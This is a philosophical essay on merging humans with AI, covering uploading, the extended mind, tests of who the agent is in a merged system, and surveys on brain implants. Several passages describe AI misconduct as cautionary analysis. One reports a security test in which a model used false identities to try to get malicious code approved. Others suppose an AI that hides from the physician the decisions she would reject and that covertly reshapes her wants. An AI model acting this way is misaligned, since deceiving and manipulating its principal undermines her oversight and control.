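Schneider would rather test whether chips can preserve consciousness. In her chip test, surgeons put a chip in a part of the brain that supports consciousness, and researchers look for signs that the patient's experience has changed, including what the patient reports. If every chip failed, Schneider and Corabi argue, people could replace only the parts of the brain that work unconsciously. Working memory's limit of about four chunks would then cap how much anyone could gain from chips. But a chip that perfectly copied the function of the neurons it replaced would also preserve the patient's reports, whether or not any experience remained. The test could therefore show that some chips fail, but proving that a chip keeps a person conscious would still require an argument like Chalmers's.

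He then asks whether the conscious result would be the same person. He imagines surgeons replacing 1 percent of a man's brain each month for 100 months. Losing 1 percent doesn't turn the man into someone else, so he is the same person each month as the month before, and therefore at the end. A critic can object that removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet eventually the heap is gone. Survival might likewise diminish by degrees. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might then be slowly killing everyone. He gives most weight to the unbroken stream of consciousness, which gradual replacement could preserve. He would be happy to undergo gradual replacement if the alternative were an increasingly slow biological life, but he would hesitate to undergo a scan that destroyed his brain.

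Corabi and Schneider object that even gradual uploading includes a dramatic moment when a computer assembles the data and the copy comes into being. Chalmers thinks they misunderstand the procedure. The brain goes from wholly biological to 99 percent biological, then 98, and the artificial parts work with the living ones throughout, so there is no such moment. Corabi and Schneider also argue that someone could gradually upload a person to two places at once. Chalmers answers that if both sets of new parts were driving the same remaining brain, the whole would naturally count as one system.

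The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield doubts uploading for a different reason: neurons constantly adapt. Chalmers replies that a simulation can include the chemistry behind this, though it would have to be more detailed. Eon's fly partly supports both views, since it can walk without a model of how connections change, but it can't learn.

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that the speed of replacement shouldn't matter to whether the person survives. At 1,000 neurons a second, replacing a whole brain would take about 1,000 days. Surgeons could speed up until they replaced everything at once, and no particular speed seems to be the one above which the patient dies. They conclude that gradual replacement and copying either both preserve the person or both fail to.

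Weber replies in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* that the speed of replacement matters because it affects what causes an object's next state. A lasting object largely causes its own future through its established parts, and a new part must work with the others for some time before it counts as established. In Weber's example, an object has 100 parts and a new part takes three steps to become established. Replacing one part per step leaves 97 established parts at any time, and replacing ten leaves 70. Replacing everything at once leaves none, so the result is a different object. On this account, a brain whose living tissue is gradually replaced with silicon remains the same brain, while a scan destroys one brain and builds another.

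### Replacing a part and adding one

A neural prosthesis can restore a function that its user has lost. For example, Theodore Berger's laboratory at the University of Southern California is developing an artificial hippocampus to replace a brain region that people need to form new memories. By contrast, a module that designs proteins would give the physician a function that no part of her brain ever had.

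Chalmers's main arguments apply only to replacement. He can infer that the physician's experience stays the same because each new part does what the old one did and her behavior doesn't change. A protein module has no old part to match, and it changes her behavior as soon as she uses it. The argument from fading can't show whether the module would leave her consciousness untouched or alter it in ways nobody can predict.

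Chalmers comes closest to discussing the addition of modules to a mind in a brief remark on enhancement. He imagines a mind changing gradually, one component at a time, to a wholly different architecture. If each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before, he thinks it is reasonable to hold that the person survives. This could cover added modules, but only if each addition preserves that continuity. A perfect substitute guarantees continuity because it does the same job as the original, but a designer of new modules would have to show it separately for each one.

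In *The Future of the Mind*, Schneider imagines a person who adds a chip for working memory, another for internet access years later, and then many more. She asks, "At what point will you even be you?" She and Corabi add that, for all we know, even one chip might break psychological continuity too severely for the person to survive. That seems overcautious for a chip that only does arithmetic, since people gain abilities throughout their lives and survive. The worry is more plausible for a module that supplies most of a person's thoughts.

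### Modules that grow from 10 to 99.9 percent

Suppose that the physician is now a complete upload and that she survived the uploading. Engineers add modules but never alter the uploaded part. If that part does 1 unit of processing and the modules do *m* units, the modules' share of the total is *m*/(1 + *m*).

| Modules' share | Units done by modules | Units done by the uploaded part |
|---|---|---|
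| 10% | 0.11 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1 |

All of the uploaded part remains and does as much as it ever did, whereas almost none of her original brain would remain if engineers had replaced 99.9 percent of it. It seems easy to say that she has survived, but harder to say whether she has become the whole system or is still the uploaded part, now attached to something much larger. If she is only that part, she is alive but has gained nothing that a superintelligence serving her could not have provided.

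We can adapt Weber's model to this case. Going from 10 to 99.9 percent makes the system 900 times larger. If it grows by 1 percent per step and a new part still takes three steps to become established, about 97 percent of the system consists of established parts at any time. That matches Weber's slow replacement, though the growth takes 684 steps. If the system doubles at every step, it needs about ten steps, but only an eighth of it is established at any time.

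Slow growth therefore passes Weber's test and gives us one continuing system, but that doesn't make the system the physician. Suppose a woman runs a business alone and over the years hires 999 employees. At the start she makes every decision. By the end, she and the business have both survived, but she is one of a thousand people in it. Weber's argument for survival also requires the continuing brain to support the person's mental life. When silicon neurons replace the old ones, this follows from the assumption that they work the same way, but there is no such assumption for added modules.

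The share of processing is also a poor guide to how much the physician has changed. A module that simulates molecules might take up 99.9 percent of the processing and be no more a part of her than a calculator is, while one that ranks what she cares about might change her far more with less than 1 percent.

Suppose that for twenty years after her upload, she stores new memories only in a module. If engineers then disconnect it, the uploaded part still works perfectly, but she remembers nothing that happened after the upload. On the pattern view, she has lost part of herself. If they disconnect the protein module instead, she loses an ability but still remembers wanting a cure and using the module to look for one. The pattern view therefore gives her more reason to count the memory module as part of herself. If she was her living brain, however, she died when the company uploaded her, and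 keeping the uploaded part intact does nothing for her.

Turner and Schneider warn that even enhancements that only supplement a brain could end the person if they are radical enough. The added modules could come to supply nearly every thought and memory that determines what the system thinks next. The uploaded part would still be running, with every emulated neuron working, and the physician inside it might still want her cure, but that wish would have no effect on the rest of the system. On the pattern view, the larger system would then no longer be her.

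## Philosophical arguments on who the agent would be

The physician could survive inside a merged system and still decide nothing that it does, so her survival would not settle whether she is its agent. For an enhanced human, the AI might be an added faculty, and philosophers have a well-known argument that something outside the skull can become a faculty of a person.

### A notebook as part of a mind

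*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

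Clark and Chalmers rely on a rule of thumb called the parity principle. If something in the world does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, then it is part of the thinking. For example, players of the video game Tetris can rotate a falling shape in their minds, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button, which takes about 300. Clark and Chalmers imagine a player with an implant that rotates the shape as fast as the button does. If using the implant counts as thinking, they see no good reason to treat the button differently, since the two differ only in location.

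A useful object must meet certain conditions to count as part of a person's mind. Otto rarely acts without checking his notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information in it, and he automatically accepts what he reads. Each entry is also there because he consciously accepted it in the past, though Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this last condition is necessary. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark keeps the conditions of reliability, trust and easy access, and says that looking things up on Google with a phone would fail the condition of trust.

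If a notebook can be part of Otto's mind, it can be part of Otto. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) extends this conclusion to AI systems, which under the right conditions would be as much a part of a person as her brain or ear. Clark and Chalmers write that interfering with someone's surroundings might then be as serious as interfering with the person. They leave open whether Otto would believe an entry someone else had slipped into his notebook.

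The physician's AI would easily meet the conditions of reliability and access. But Otto wrote the entries in his notebook himself, while her AI would tell her things about proteins that she had never known. In that respect, it is more like a colleague who gives her answers than like her own memory.

Clark applied the argument to generative AI in 2025. In an interview that Stephen Downes quotes, Clark says people will get used to extending their minds with "more personalized A.I." He also recommends what he calls extended cognitive hygiene. *Doom Researching* (2026) explains this as taking as much care over the thinking we let AI do for us as over what we let into our own minds.

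The advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with the condition of trust. The AI becomes part of the physician's mind only if she accepts its answers more or less automatically, and hygiene requires her to question them. Clark could reply that she should choose her AI carefully and then trust it, as people trust a good memory. That works for Otto's notebook, whose entries stay as he wrote them, but an AI produces new answers every day.

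*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) argues that an AI model of someone becomes part of their thinking only if it predicts them accurately, the two adapt to each other, and each affects what the other does. By this standard, an AI that secretly predicted all of a physician's choices would model her mind without being part of it.

### The AI as the thinker and the person as its notebook

These conditions don't determine which part is the thinker and which is the notebook. Suppose the AI runs the search for a cure and consults the physician whenever it needs to know whether a side effect is acceptable. Her brain is always connected, she answers within a second, and the AI puts her answer into its plan without checking it. If a program inside the AI supplied the same answers, we would call that program part of the AI's reasoning. By the parity principle, her brain is then also part of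 the AI's reasoning, with her in the role of the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers allow that one person can hold part of another's mind. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered a name and relied on his wife, Nell, to recognize people for him. They also suggest that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favorite meals might even hold some of the customer's desires.

Smart (2017), in *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet*, describes human-extended machine cognition, in which people extend the cognition of a machine. Possible examples include systems in which software draws on many people over the internet for work that computers do badly. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* adds that the devices people use to access online systems also give those systems access to people. A brain implant would provide very good access in both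 directions.

Clark replies to this reversal that human thinking can spread beyond the body but stays centered on the organism, which "remains the core and currently the most active element". The word "currently" limits this claim to the present, and it would stop being true of a merged system once the AI became the most active element.

Smart also describes a weaker relationship, in which people shape a machine's thinking without being part of it. Amazon's recommendation software depends on records of what customers buy, but the customers are not components of the software. The physician might likewise be only a source of data for her AI. *The Library Theorem* (2026) treats an AI that consults an indexed store of files as a different cognitive system from the AI alone, but only while the AI consults the store. This suggests that even if the physician were part of the system at first, she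 would stop being part of it once the AI could predict her answers and no longer asked her.

The extended mind argument can therefore show at most that the physician and her AI form one thinking system, not that the system is hers.

### Objections to the extended mind

*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Adams and Aizawa, opens with a joke about a pencil that thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of mistaking being connected to something for being part of it. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are closely connected to the muscle, but they are not part of it.

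Clark replies that a part of a mind doesn't have to think by itself, just as a single neuron doesn't. Whether a notebook belongs to the mind depends on how the information stored in it guides the reasoning and behavior of the whole. This is a fair reply, but it makes what belongs to the mind depend on a judgment about what the whole is, which is what is in dispute for a merged system.

Adams and Aizawa also propose that a cognitive process must involve content that doesn't get its meaning from convention. The word "museum" in Otto's notebook means what it does because English speakers use it that way, whereas his thought of a museum needs no such agreement. Clark responds with imaginary Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and read them later. He says we would count these pictures as part of the Martians' memory, even though the words in them have conventional meanings.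 The objection is even weaker against an AI than against a notebook, because most of the AI's internal states formed during training without anyone assigning them meanings.

Critics also object that notebooks and brains work too differently to belong to one kind of system. For example, people tend to remember the first and last items on a list, but a notebook shows no such pattern. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of theorists who don't need the two to be alike and who hold that a tool can extend a mind by doing what the brain does badly. This view suits merger well, since people would want an implant to remember the whole list.

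Clark discusses an objection by Kim Sterelny that bears more directly on implants. Sterelny argues that signals within the body come from parts that evolved to cooperate, so the brain has little need to check them. Signals from outside may come from someone who wants to deceive us, so we treat them with more suspicion. Clark grants that people can be manipulated but points out that they don't check everything they perceive.

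A brain link would remove much of the protection that Sterelny describes, because a company's messages would come from inside the skull, and people are least suspicious of information that comes from there. The more completely the AI met Clark's conditions for being part of the physician's mind, the less likely she would be to notice it steering her.

### Four tests

To find out who the agent is, we can look at what each part contributes to the system's choices.

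In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. The physician and her AI might each qualify, so we have to trace where the goal behind a particular action came from. If the AI tests a molecule because she wants to walk without pain, the goal is hers.

But whoever sets a goal may not be the one who chooses the means. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, recounts a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. People gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model a goal, and the model came up with its own way to pursue it, inventing several false identities and trying to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Humans also get many of their goals from parents, employers and advertisements, and we still regard them as agents.

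**Which part prevails in a disagreement.** The philosopher Keith Butler, whom Clark quotes, says that control always lies inside the head, because the brain ultimately decides what a person does with a notebook. If the physician would stop a treatment and the AI would continue it, we can see which decision is carried out.

Clark replies that, by the same reasoning, if the frontal lobes had the final say within the brain, the rest of the brain would absurdly no longer be part of the mind. He is right that something can be part of a mind without having the final say, but having the final say may still put one part in charge of another. A more practical weakness of this test is that the physician and the AI may rarely disagree openly. The AI could avoid disputes by persuading her beforehand, or by never telling her about the choices she would reject.

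**Replacing the human or the AI.** One thought experiment reruns the same month with the same AI but a different patient, who has the same disease and different values. Another keeps the physician and substitutes a different AI of equal ability. If changing the patient would alter most of the choices and changing the AI would alter few, the choices depend mainly on the human.

However, influence isn't the same as agency. If the system tosses a coin to pick one of two research programs, the toss may completely change the months that follow, but the coin isn't an agent. The effect of replacing the physician also depends on who the replacement is. A patient who resembled the physician would change little, while one who didn't want to live would change almost everything.

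To test which part of a merged physician and AI is the agent, we can separate the two and see whether each still has goals and acts on them. A part that stops pursuing anything when it is alone was probably a tool.

This shows what each part can do by itself, which may differ from what it does in the system. For example, an employee who has followed orders for years can start a project of her own on the day she resigns. The system's dependence on a part can also mislead us, since nobody can act without a heart even though the heart doesn't make decisions.

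### Whether the whole is a new agent

The tests assume that the agent is either the human or the AI, but it could be the two together. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a company, a court or a state can be an agent in its own right. List reasons that economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as having beliefs and goals. The pedestrians on a street are not a group agent, because nothing they do together needs that kind of explanation.

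A group can even reach a decision that most of its members oppose. Suppose a merged system consists of the physician, a planning module and a safety module, and takes a drug only if the drug is effective and safe.

| | Does it work? | Is it safe? | Take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | Yes | No | No |
| Planning module | No | Yes | No |
| Safety module | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

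If the system votes on each of the first two questions and then draws the conclusion, it takes the drug, although two of its three parts would refuse. To explain this, we have to refer to the system's own judgments and its rule for combining them, because neither what the physician wanted nor what most of the parts wanted explains it.

According to Fourie, Manuel Velasquez objects that a company's actions always originate in its members. On his view, we can speak as if a company had intentions, but it doesn't really have them, because it has no conscious mind. List could accept that a company isn't conscious, since being an agent in his sense doesn't require consciousness.

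In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox assumes that AI can't yet grasp moral matters, so a group with both human and AI members has to get its moral understanding from its humans. The group is culpable for an action only if humans play an appropriate part in bringing it about. For example, the physician's AI might buy tissue samples that a clinic had taken without consent. If nobody designed the system to raise such purchases with her, on this view the merged system could do wrong without being culpable.

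Calling the whole an agent doesn't answer the original question. A firm is a group agent whether its owner makes every important decision or signs whatever the managers give her. We would still want to know which owner the physician resembles.

### Ten thousand decisions a day

Suppose the physician's AI runs her laboratory, her finances and her correspondence. It proposes 10,000 decisions a day. She sees 20 of them and overrules one, and the AI carries out the rest. Reviewing all 10,000 at a minute each would take her nearly seven days without sleep.

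The goals the AI works from are hers. She wants a cure, wants to understand it, and wants to keep her house.

She also wins every open disagreement, because the AI gives way whenever she overrules it. But she can't disagree with the 9,980 decisions she never sees. If the AI picks her 20 at random, her rejecting one of them suggests that she would reject 5 percent of the others, or 499 a day. Because the sample is so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 2,500. After 100 days at the same rate, the range would narrow to roughly 400 to 600.

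The AI might instead show her the decisions she is most likely to dislike. The decisions she didn't see would then probably include far fewer that she would reject, and her veto would be much more effective. An AI trying to avoid interference would show her the decisions she was sure to approve. She would have the same power to overrule the AI in all three arrangements, so how it picks the 20 decisions matters more than her right to refuse them.

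If a patient with different values took her place and 3,000 of the day's decisions came out differently, then her values shape thousands of choices that she never sees. If only the decision she overruled changed, she has very little influence on the day. Counting decisions can still mislead, because some matter much more than others. Her veto might concern the wording of an email, or it might reject a drug that would leave her infertile and so redirect the laboratory for a year.

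When engineers disconnect the AI, she still wants the cure and goes back to searching for it slowly. When they disconnect her instead, the AI can go on making nearly the same decisions the next day. Over the following months, it would increasingly act on outdated wishes, like an executor carrying out a will. Both parts can act alone, so the AI is more than an instrument.

If the physician's values shape thousands of the decisions, she is an agent who delegates most of the choosing to the AI. It chooses on her behalf, so the arrangement is close to being served by it. If her values shape almost none of them, the AI runs her affairs and lets her correct it once a day.

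### When the AI has shaped what she wants

Suppose this has gone on for five years. At the start, the physician wanted to understand her cure. The AI found that explanations took her time and slowed its work, so it made them slightly duller each month and praised her when she skipped them. She now says she has no interest in how the drug works. Writing assistants have already shifted people's opinions in experiments, so a milder form of this influence does not require superintelligence.

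The AI still acts on her wishes, but it produced this wish itself. She still wins every disagreement, but she rarely disagrees any more. A record of her vetoes would show fewer each year, which would make it look as though the AI were understanding her better.

In this case, the effect of replacing her depends on when it happens. If another patient replaces her today, many decisions change because the new patient wants explanations. If the replacement had happened five years ago, the AI would have made that patient less curious too, and today's decisions would be much the same. The human therefore seems to have great influence over one day, but she has little over five years. Replacing the AI five years ago with one that enjoyed explaining things would have changed a great deal.

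Disconnecting the AI would also be informative. If the physician's curiosity returned after a month, the AI would have been suppressing it. If it never returned, the new preference would be hers in the sense that she could keep it without help, though the AI would still have caused it.

People often change what others want, and a good teacher does so on purpose, but a student who is given reasons can reject them. The physician's AI gave her no reasons and, to work faster, changed what she wanted in a way that worked only while she didn't notice. If it had told her in the first year that she was losing two months of treatment to explanations, and she had decided to do without them, the preference would have been her own even though the AI prompted it.

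Clark and Chalmers's uncertain fourth condition, that Otto consciously accepted each entry in the past, therefore matters more for wants than for addresses. An address is just as useful if Otto doesn't remember writing it down, but a want that somebody else wrote into the physician makes her a weaker candidate for being the agent, even if every later decision follows from it.

### Computers built from human neurons

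Living human brain cells do not guarantee that a merged system remains at least partly a human agent, as computers built from cultured neurons show. The Australian company Cortical Labs launched one such computer, the CL1, in 2025. It contains neurons grown from human stem cells on a chip. Electrodes stimulate the cells and record their activity, and a life-support system keeps them alive.

In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at the company described an earlier system, in which about 800,000 human or mouse cells played a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses represented the ball's position, and software turned the cells' activity into movements of the paddle. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss, and their rallies became longer with practice.

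The researchers made hitting the ball the goal and decided which activity moved the paddle up, so the cells had no way to refuse the game. Mouse cells could replace the human ones and still play. Without the computer, the neurons would keep firing, but their activity would have no ball or paddle to affect. In some of these cultures all the brain cells were human, but by the four tests none of the cultures was a human agent.

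Some philosophers would expect living cells to have an advantage in qualifying as agents. Fourie describes enactivist accounts, which ground agency in how living things are organized. On these accounts, an agent maintains its own boundary, has standards that come from its need to stay alive, and actively regulates its exchanges with its surroundings. Researchers who applied these conditions to large language models concluded that the models were not agents. The neurons in a CL1 are alive, but they depend on the machine for survival, and it controls everything that reaches them.

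The same could happen to a whole person. If the AI decided when to consult the physician, what to show her and how to use her answers, it would be regulating the exchange, even though only she was alive. Adding laboratory-grown brain tissue to her, as Kitamura proposes, would not give her back control. A faithful upload with no living cells could pass all four tests for the human if its goals and choices directed the AI.

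### Definite answers and matters of degree

The question has a definite answer when all four tests agree. When Noland Arbaugh moves a cursor with his implant, he is the agent and the decoder is his instrument by every test. There is no evidence of a human agent in the CL1's dish.

Cases between these are uncertain partly because they differ by degree. There is no exact number of decisions at which the physician stops running her affairs, just as there is no number of consultations at which a notebook becomes part of Otto's memory. Clark and Chalmers accept that intermediate cases may have no definite answer.

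The rest of the difficulty in saying who the agent is comes from conflict between the tests. After five years with the manipulative AI, the physician wins every disagreement but has lost control of where her goals come from. More precise measurements wouldn't settle whether she is the agent, because she has one kind of control and lacks another. Saying which kind she has is more informative than giving her an intermediate score.

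Researchers disagree in similar ways. *Vocabulary at the Living–Machine Interface* compares three traditions that study people joined to machines. Cyberneticists treat the machine as an extension of the person's agency, researchers on distributed cognition attribute agency to the whole network, and researchers on hybrid intelligence treat agency as something designers adjust for each task.

Setting the balance between human and AI control separately for each task suits the physician best, because her system can have a definite agent for one decision and a different one for the next. She chose which disease to attack, and the AI chose the molecule. If she rejected one drug because of its side effects, she was the agent of that decision even if the AI made the other 9,999 that day.

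Courts can't always leave open the question of who the agent is, because somebody has to pay for the damage when a decision goes wrong. Fourie separates legal agency from moral agency, and a company already has the first whether or not it has the second. A legislature could make a merged person liable for everything her AI does in her name, including decisions she never saw, much as employers are liable for mistakes their staff make at work.

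## Ethical arguments and surveys on whether merger is worth wanting

A court could hold the physician liable for her AI's decisions without asking whether she was wise to merge with it. People who favor self-enhancement hope for achievement and understanding, while people who would rather be served hope for comfort and safety. As a middle course, merger ought to offer some of each.

Merger does poorly on comfort and safety. A superintelligence that served a physician could cure her without surgery, whereas an implant would expose her brain to intruders and to a hostile AI. The case for merger therefore depends mostly on achievement and understanding.

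### Danaher on becoming passive

Danaher (2019), in *Automation and Utopia*, argues that human obsolescence is imminent, meaning that people's activity will matter less, not that they will die out. He welcomes this in paid work, which he considers bad for most people most of the time. Outside work, he thinks automation threatens people by blocking achievement, making the world harder to understand, monopolizing their attention, manipulating them, and turning them into "moral patients", who receive well-being but no longer bring about change.

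In FUTURES Podcast's *Cyborg or Virtual Utopia?*, Danaher explains that much of the meaning in people's lives comes from making a difference through their own actions. Someone who hands a task to a machine gets the result but no longer makes the difference. He illustrates this with the Pixar film *WALL-E*, in which humans float around a spaceship in chairs, living on fast food and light entertainment, while robots fly the ship.

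Many Americans have a similar worry. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 64 percent of US adults agreed that AI would "undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life" by replacing people in most tasks. The other 36 percent preferred a statement that AI would help people find greater purpose by freeing them from most routine tasks. The two statements describe different futures, so the answers may partly reflect how much people expect AI to take over.

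Becoming cyborgs could give people back an active role in events. According to Pitts's review of Danaher's *Automation and Utopia*, it would let humans keep the "cognitive niche", the role of intelligent problem-solver that gave the species its early advantage. Danaher also values cyborgs who don't compete with machines. His example is Neil Harbisson, a colorblind artist with an antenna in his skull that turns colors into vibrations he can hear. Danaher admires him for exploring a new way of being human.

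Danaher's ethical doubts mostly concern upgrades meant to keep people competitive. Workers who already compete on education would have to compete on implants too, and perhaps only an elite could get them. He suspects cyborgs would outdo machines mainly at physical jobs, such as warehouse work in a powered exoskeleton, and these jobs are often among the least pleasant and least valued. His practical doubt comes from an earlier debate about drugs meant to improve thinking. Philosophers spent years on the ethics of these drugs, which turned out to do very little.

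Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, which doesn't have to involve headsets or simulations. It is modeled on games as the philosopher Bernard Suits defined them. A game has a goal, rules that forbid the easiest way of reaching it, and players who accept those rules so that they can play. Golfers, for example, accept that they can't carry the ball to the hole. Danaher thinks people could develop skill and virtue in games and never run out of new ones, while still having families and helping their neighbors. He chooses this option largely because he thinks people could reach it sooner, and he would put the cyborg option "on the back burner". Sorgner, replying to his critics, counts Danaher among the defenders of classic transhumanism.

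Pitts finds Danaher's comparison of cyborgs and virtual worlds uneven. He argues that Danaher doesn't convincingly explain how virtual worlds would avoid the ethical problems of cyborgs, or what would stop the owners of a simulation from exploiting the people in it.

### An answer for the cyborg option

A defender of merger could say that games restore people's agency only where little depends on it. The physician might become the world's best player of some difficult game and still have to wait for a machine to cure her. She would also live in a world run by systems she doesn't understand, which is one of Danaher's own five threats. A link that gave her real understanding of those systems would reduce that threat.

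Danaher's objection about the job market would also be weaker in the society he hopes for, because if everyone had a basic income, nobody would need an implant to earn a living. His remaining objection would be that the technology is far off, but he made that forecast before AI began doing a large share of research.

This answer works as long as the merged person improves the result or at least doesn't make it much worse or slower. In the earlier example, the physician and her AI took 51 hours to find a cure that the AI alone found in one. If she insists on taking part, she is choosing a slower route so that she can take it herself. By Suits's definition she is playing a game, though unlike golf, this one makes other patients wait. The cyborg option has therefore become a version of the virtual one.

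When the physician chooses what to pursue, she isn't accepting an arbitrary obstacle, because the AI needs her decision to find a cure she wants. She might decide, for example, that she would rather stay weak than become infertile. However, she could tell the AI this without an implant.

### Agar's limits on enhancement

The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), argues that people can enhance themselves too much. He accepts moderate enhancement, which keeps abilities within or close to the present human range, and opposes radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. He disputes the assumption, common among enthusiasts, that a larger improvement is always worth more. He thinks this may be true of what an ability produces but not of the value of exercising it.

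He argues that people care about each other's feats partly because they can imagine themselves performing them. An amateur runner can imagine something of what a champion goes through in the last miles of a marathon. The amateur could imagine much less of the experience of a being that finished in ten minutes on engineered legs. Radical enhancement could likewise make it harder for a person's earlier and later selves to relate to each other. If the physician could solve in seconds the problems that had filled her career, she might no longer care about the career or about the colleagues still working on those problems.

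Agar thinks external tools usually produce better results than abilities built into ourselves. A telescope, for example, can be as large as its builders can afford, whereas an improved eye has to fit in a head and work with a brain. By using tools, people can therefore have most of the practical benefits of greater power while keeping their own abilities at a human scale.

By this reasoning, merger would give the physician the worst of both. Having to work with her brain would slow the AI down, and she would still lose the human scale of her own thinking.

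In *Enhancement*, Danaher considers the related argument that limits give life its meaning. He replies that enhanced people would still have limits, and that nobody thinks life lost its meaning when medicine reduced infant mortality. This doesn't fully answer Agar, who objects only to going very far beyond the human range. Agar would probably accept an implant that let the physician keep six things in mind instead of four, but not a system in which the AI did 999 of every 1,000 steps. Danaher also objects that other people often own external tools, maintain them and watch how we use them, but the same would be true of an implant connected to a company's AI.

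The essay *Cyborgs r us* dismisses the fear that becoming a cyborg would violate human nature, but concludes that if the threat is smaller than people think, the distinctive promise is smaller too. A mild merger would leave the physician's life recognizable but give her little that a good tool could not. A radical merger might give her much more, but she might no longer value it for the reasons that made her want it.

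### Whose achievement the cure would be

Suppose that the physician gets her cure in three different ways.

| | Did she find it? | Does she understand it? | What did it cost her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced scientist, working unaided | Yes | Yes, through her own reasoning | Probably years of waiting |
| Merged scientist | It depends on which steps were hers | Perhaps only while connected | Surgery and dependence on the implant's maker |
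| Person to whom a superintelligence explains the result | No | As far as a human-sized explanation goes | Very little |

The merged scientist is the hard case. Suppose her AI did 999 of the 1,000 steps. In her one step, she might have noticed that patients taking an old blood pressure drug kept their strength for longer, which led the AI to the right protein, or she might have approved a list the AI had already ranked. Her share of the work is the same either way, but her skill helps explain the success only in the first case.

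The AI might have found the protein later without her, but that wouldn't cancel her achievement, just as Alfred Russel Wallace's independent discovery of natural selection doesn't cancel Darwin's. It would matter more if the AI had been ready to correct any mistake she made, because the search would then have succeeded whatever she chose, and she would be like a child in the passenger seat turning a toy steering wheel.

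Someone who regards the AI as part of her could credit her with all 1,000 steps, but she would have earned the credit for 999 of them by having an operation.

Danaher argues that a surgeon who operates better on an enhancing drug isn't cheating, because surgery, unlike sport, is about the outcome. A scientist who merges with an AI to cure a disease isn't cheating either, and her patients should be glad of the cure. However, the surgeon still performs the operation, so the example shows that enhancement can be fair, but not that an AI's work belongs to the person merged with it.

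Understanding is easier to test. Researchers could switch off the AI and ask her why a rejected drug failed, or what the successful one would do in a patient with a slightly different mutation. The enhanced scientist could work out the answers, while the person who received an explanation could answer some, perhaps many. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts showed that people can learn from a superhuman system and keep what they learn.

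Merger would therefore have to provide understanding that no explanation could. That understanding might be worth having even if she lost it whenever she disconnected, just as clear sight is worth having even if it depends on glasses. But she would have to know that she really understood the cure while connected and didn't just feel that she did.

### What people say about brain implants

Pew Research Center (2022) surveyed 10,260 US adults in November 2021 and asked a random half of them, 5,107 people, about brain chips. It told them that surgeons might one day implant chips that let people process information far more quickly and accurately, then asked whether they would personally want one "if you had the opportunity". Six percent said they definitely would, 14 percent probably would, 28 percent probably would not and 50 percent definitely would not. Thirteen percent said widespread use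 would be a good idea for society, and 56 percent said it would be a bad one.

The question was about faster thinking and didn't mention joining with an AI. The closest thing to merger in the survey was a chip for searching the internet by thought, which 25 percent favored and 42 percent opposed. By contrast, 77 percent favored chips that would help paralyzed people move.

Many people seem to object more to the chip than to the faster thinking. When Pew asked the whole sample about new techniques that would let some people process information far more quickly and accurately, without mentioning implants, 47 percent were excited and 23 percent concerned. Majorities also said brain chips would be more acceptable without surgery (53 percent) or if people could turn the effects on and off (59 percent). Fortune's *Most people say they’re cool with having chips implanted in their brains* (2022),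 whose headline continues "but only if they can turn them off", overstates the result, since a person can find something more acceptable and still refuse it.

In 2016, about two-thirds of Americans said they would not want a brain chip, compared with 78 percent in 2021. Opposition may not have grown, however, because Pew Research Center described the chip differently in the earlier survey, as giving healthy people a "much improved ability to concentrate and process information".

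When Neuralink announced its first human implant in January 2024, Pew Research Center's *Computer chips in human brains* revisited the 2021 survey answers. The following month, YouGov (2024) asked people in 17 countries and territories whether they would consider getting a chip implanted in their brain if the technology reached the market. Overall, 20 percent said they would. The share was 11 percent in the United States and Britain, 35 percent in Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates, and 38 percent in India, where the sample was urban. The US figure is lower than the 20 percent who told Pew they would want a chip, even though considering one is a weaker commitment than wanting one. One likely reason is that Pew's question described a benefit and YouGov's did not.

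In a British survey, people's willingness to consider a BCI that required surgery depended heavily on its purpose. El-Osta, Al Ammouri and colleagues (2025), in *Community perspectives regarding brain-computer interfaces*, asked 806 adults which kinds of BCI they would consider for various purposes, allowing more than one choice. For complete paralysis, 632 (78 percent) would consider a device that required surgery. Only 103 (13 percent) would consider one to improve their memory, attention or other mental abilities, though 390 (48 percent) would consider a device for this that did not require surgery. Most participants came from an online panel, and two-thirds had degrees, so the sample doesn't represent the country.

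People may be least willing to enhance their mental abilities. *The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* describes a preliminary experiment in which people were less willing to use BCIs that enhanced thinking than ones that enhanced movement or the senses. People also distinguish between mental abilities. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, Anders Sandberg described a study in which students were very willing to enhance their attention and memory, but only 9 percent would enhance their kindness, which they considered closer to who they were. They might therefore accept an AI module that calculates for them but refuse one that affects what they care about.

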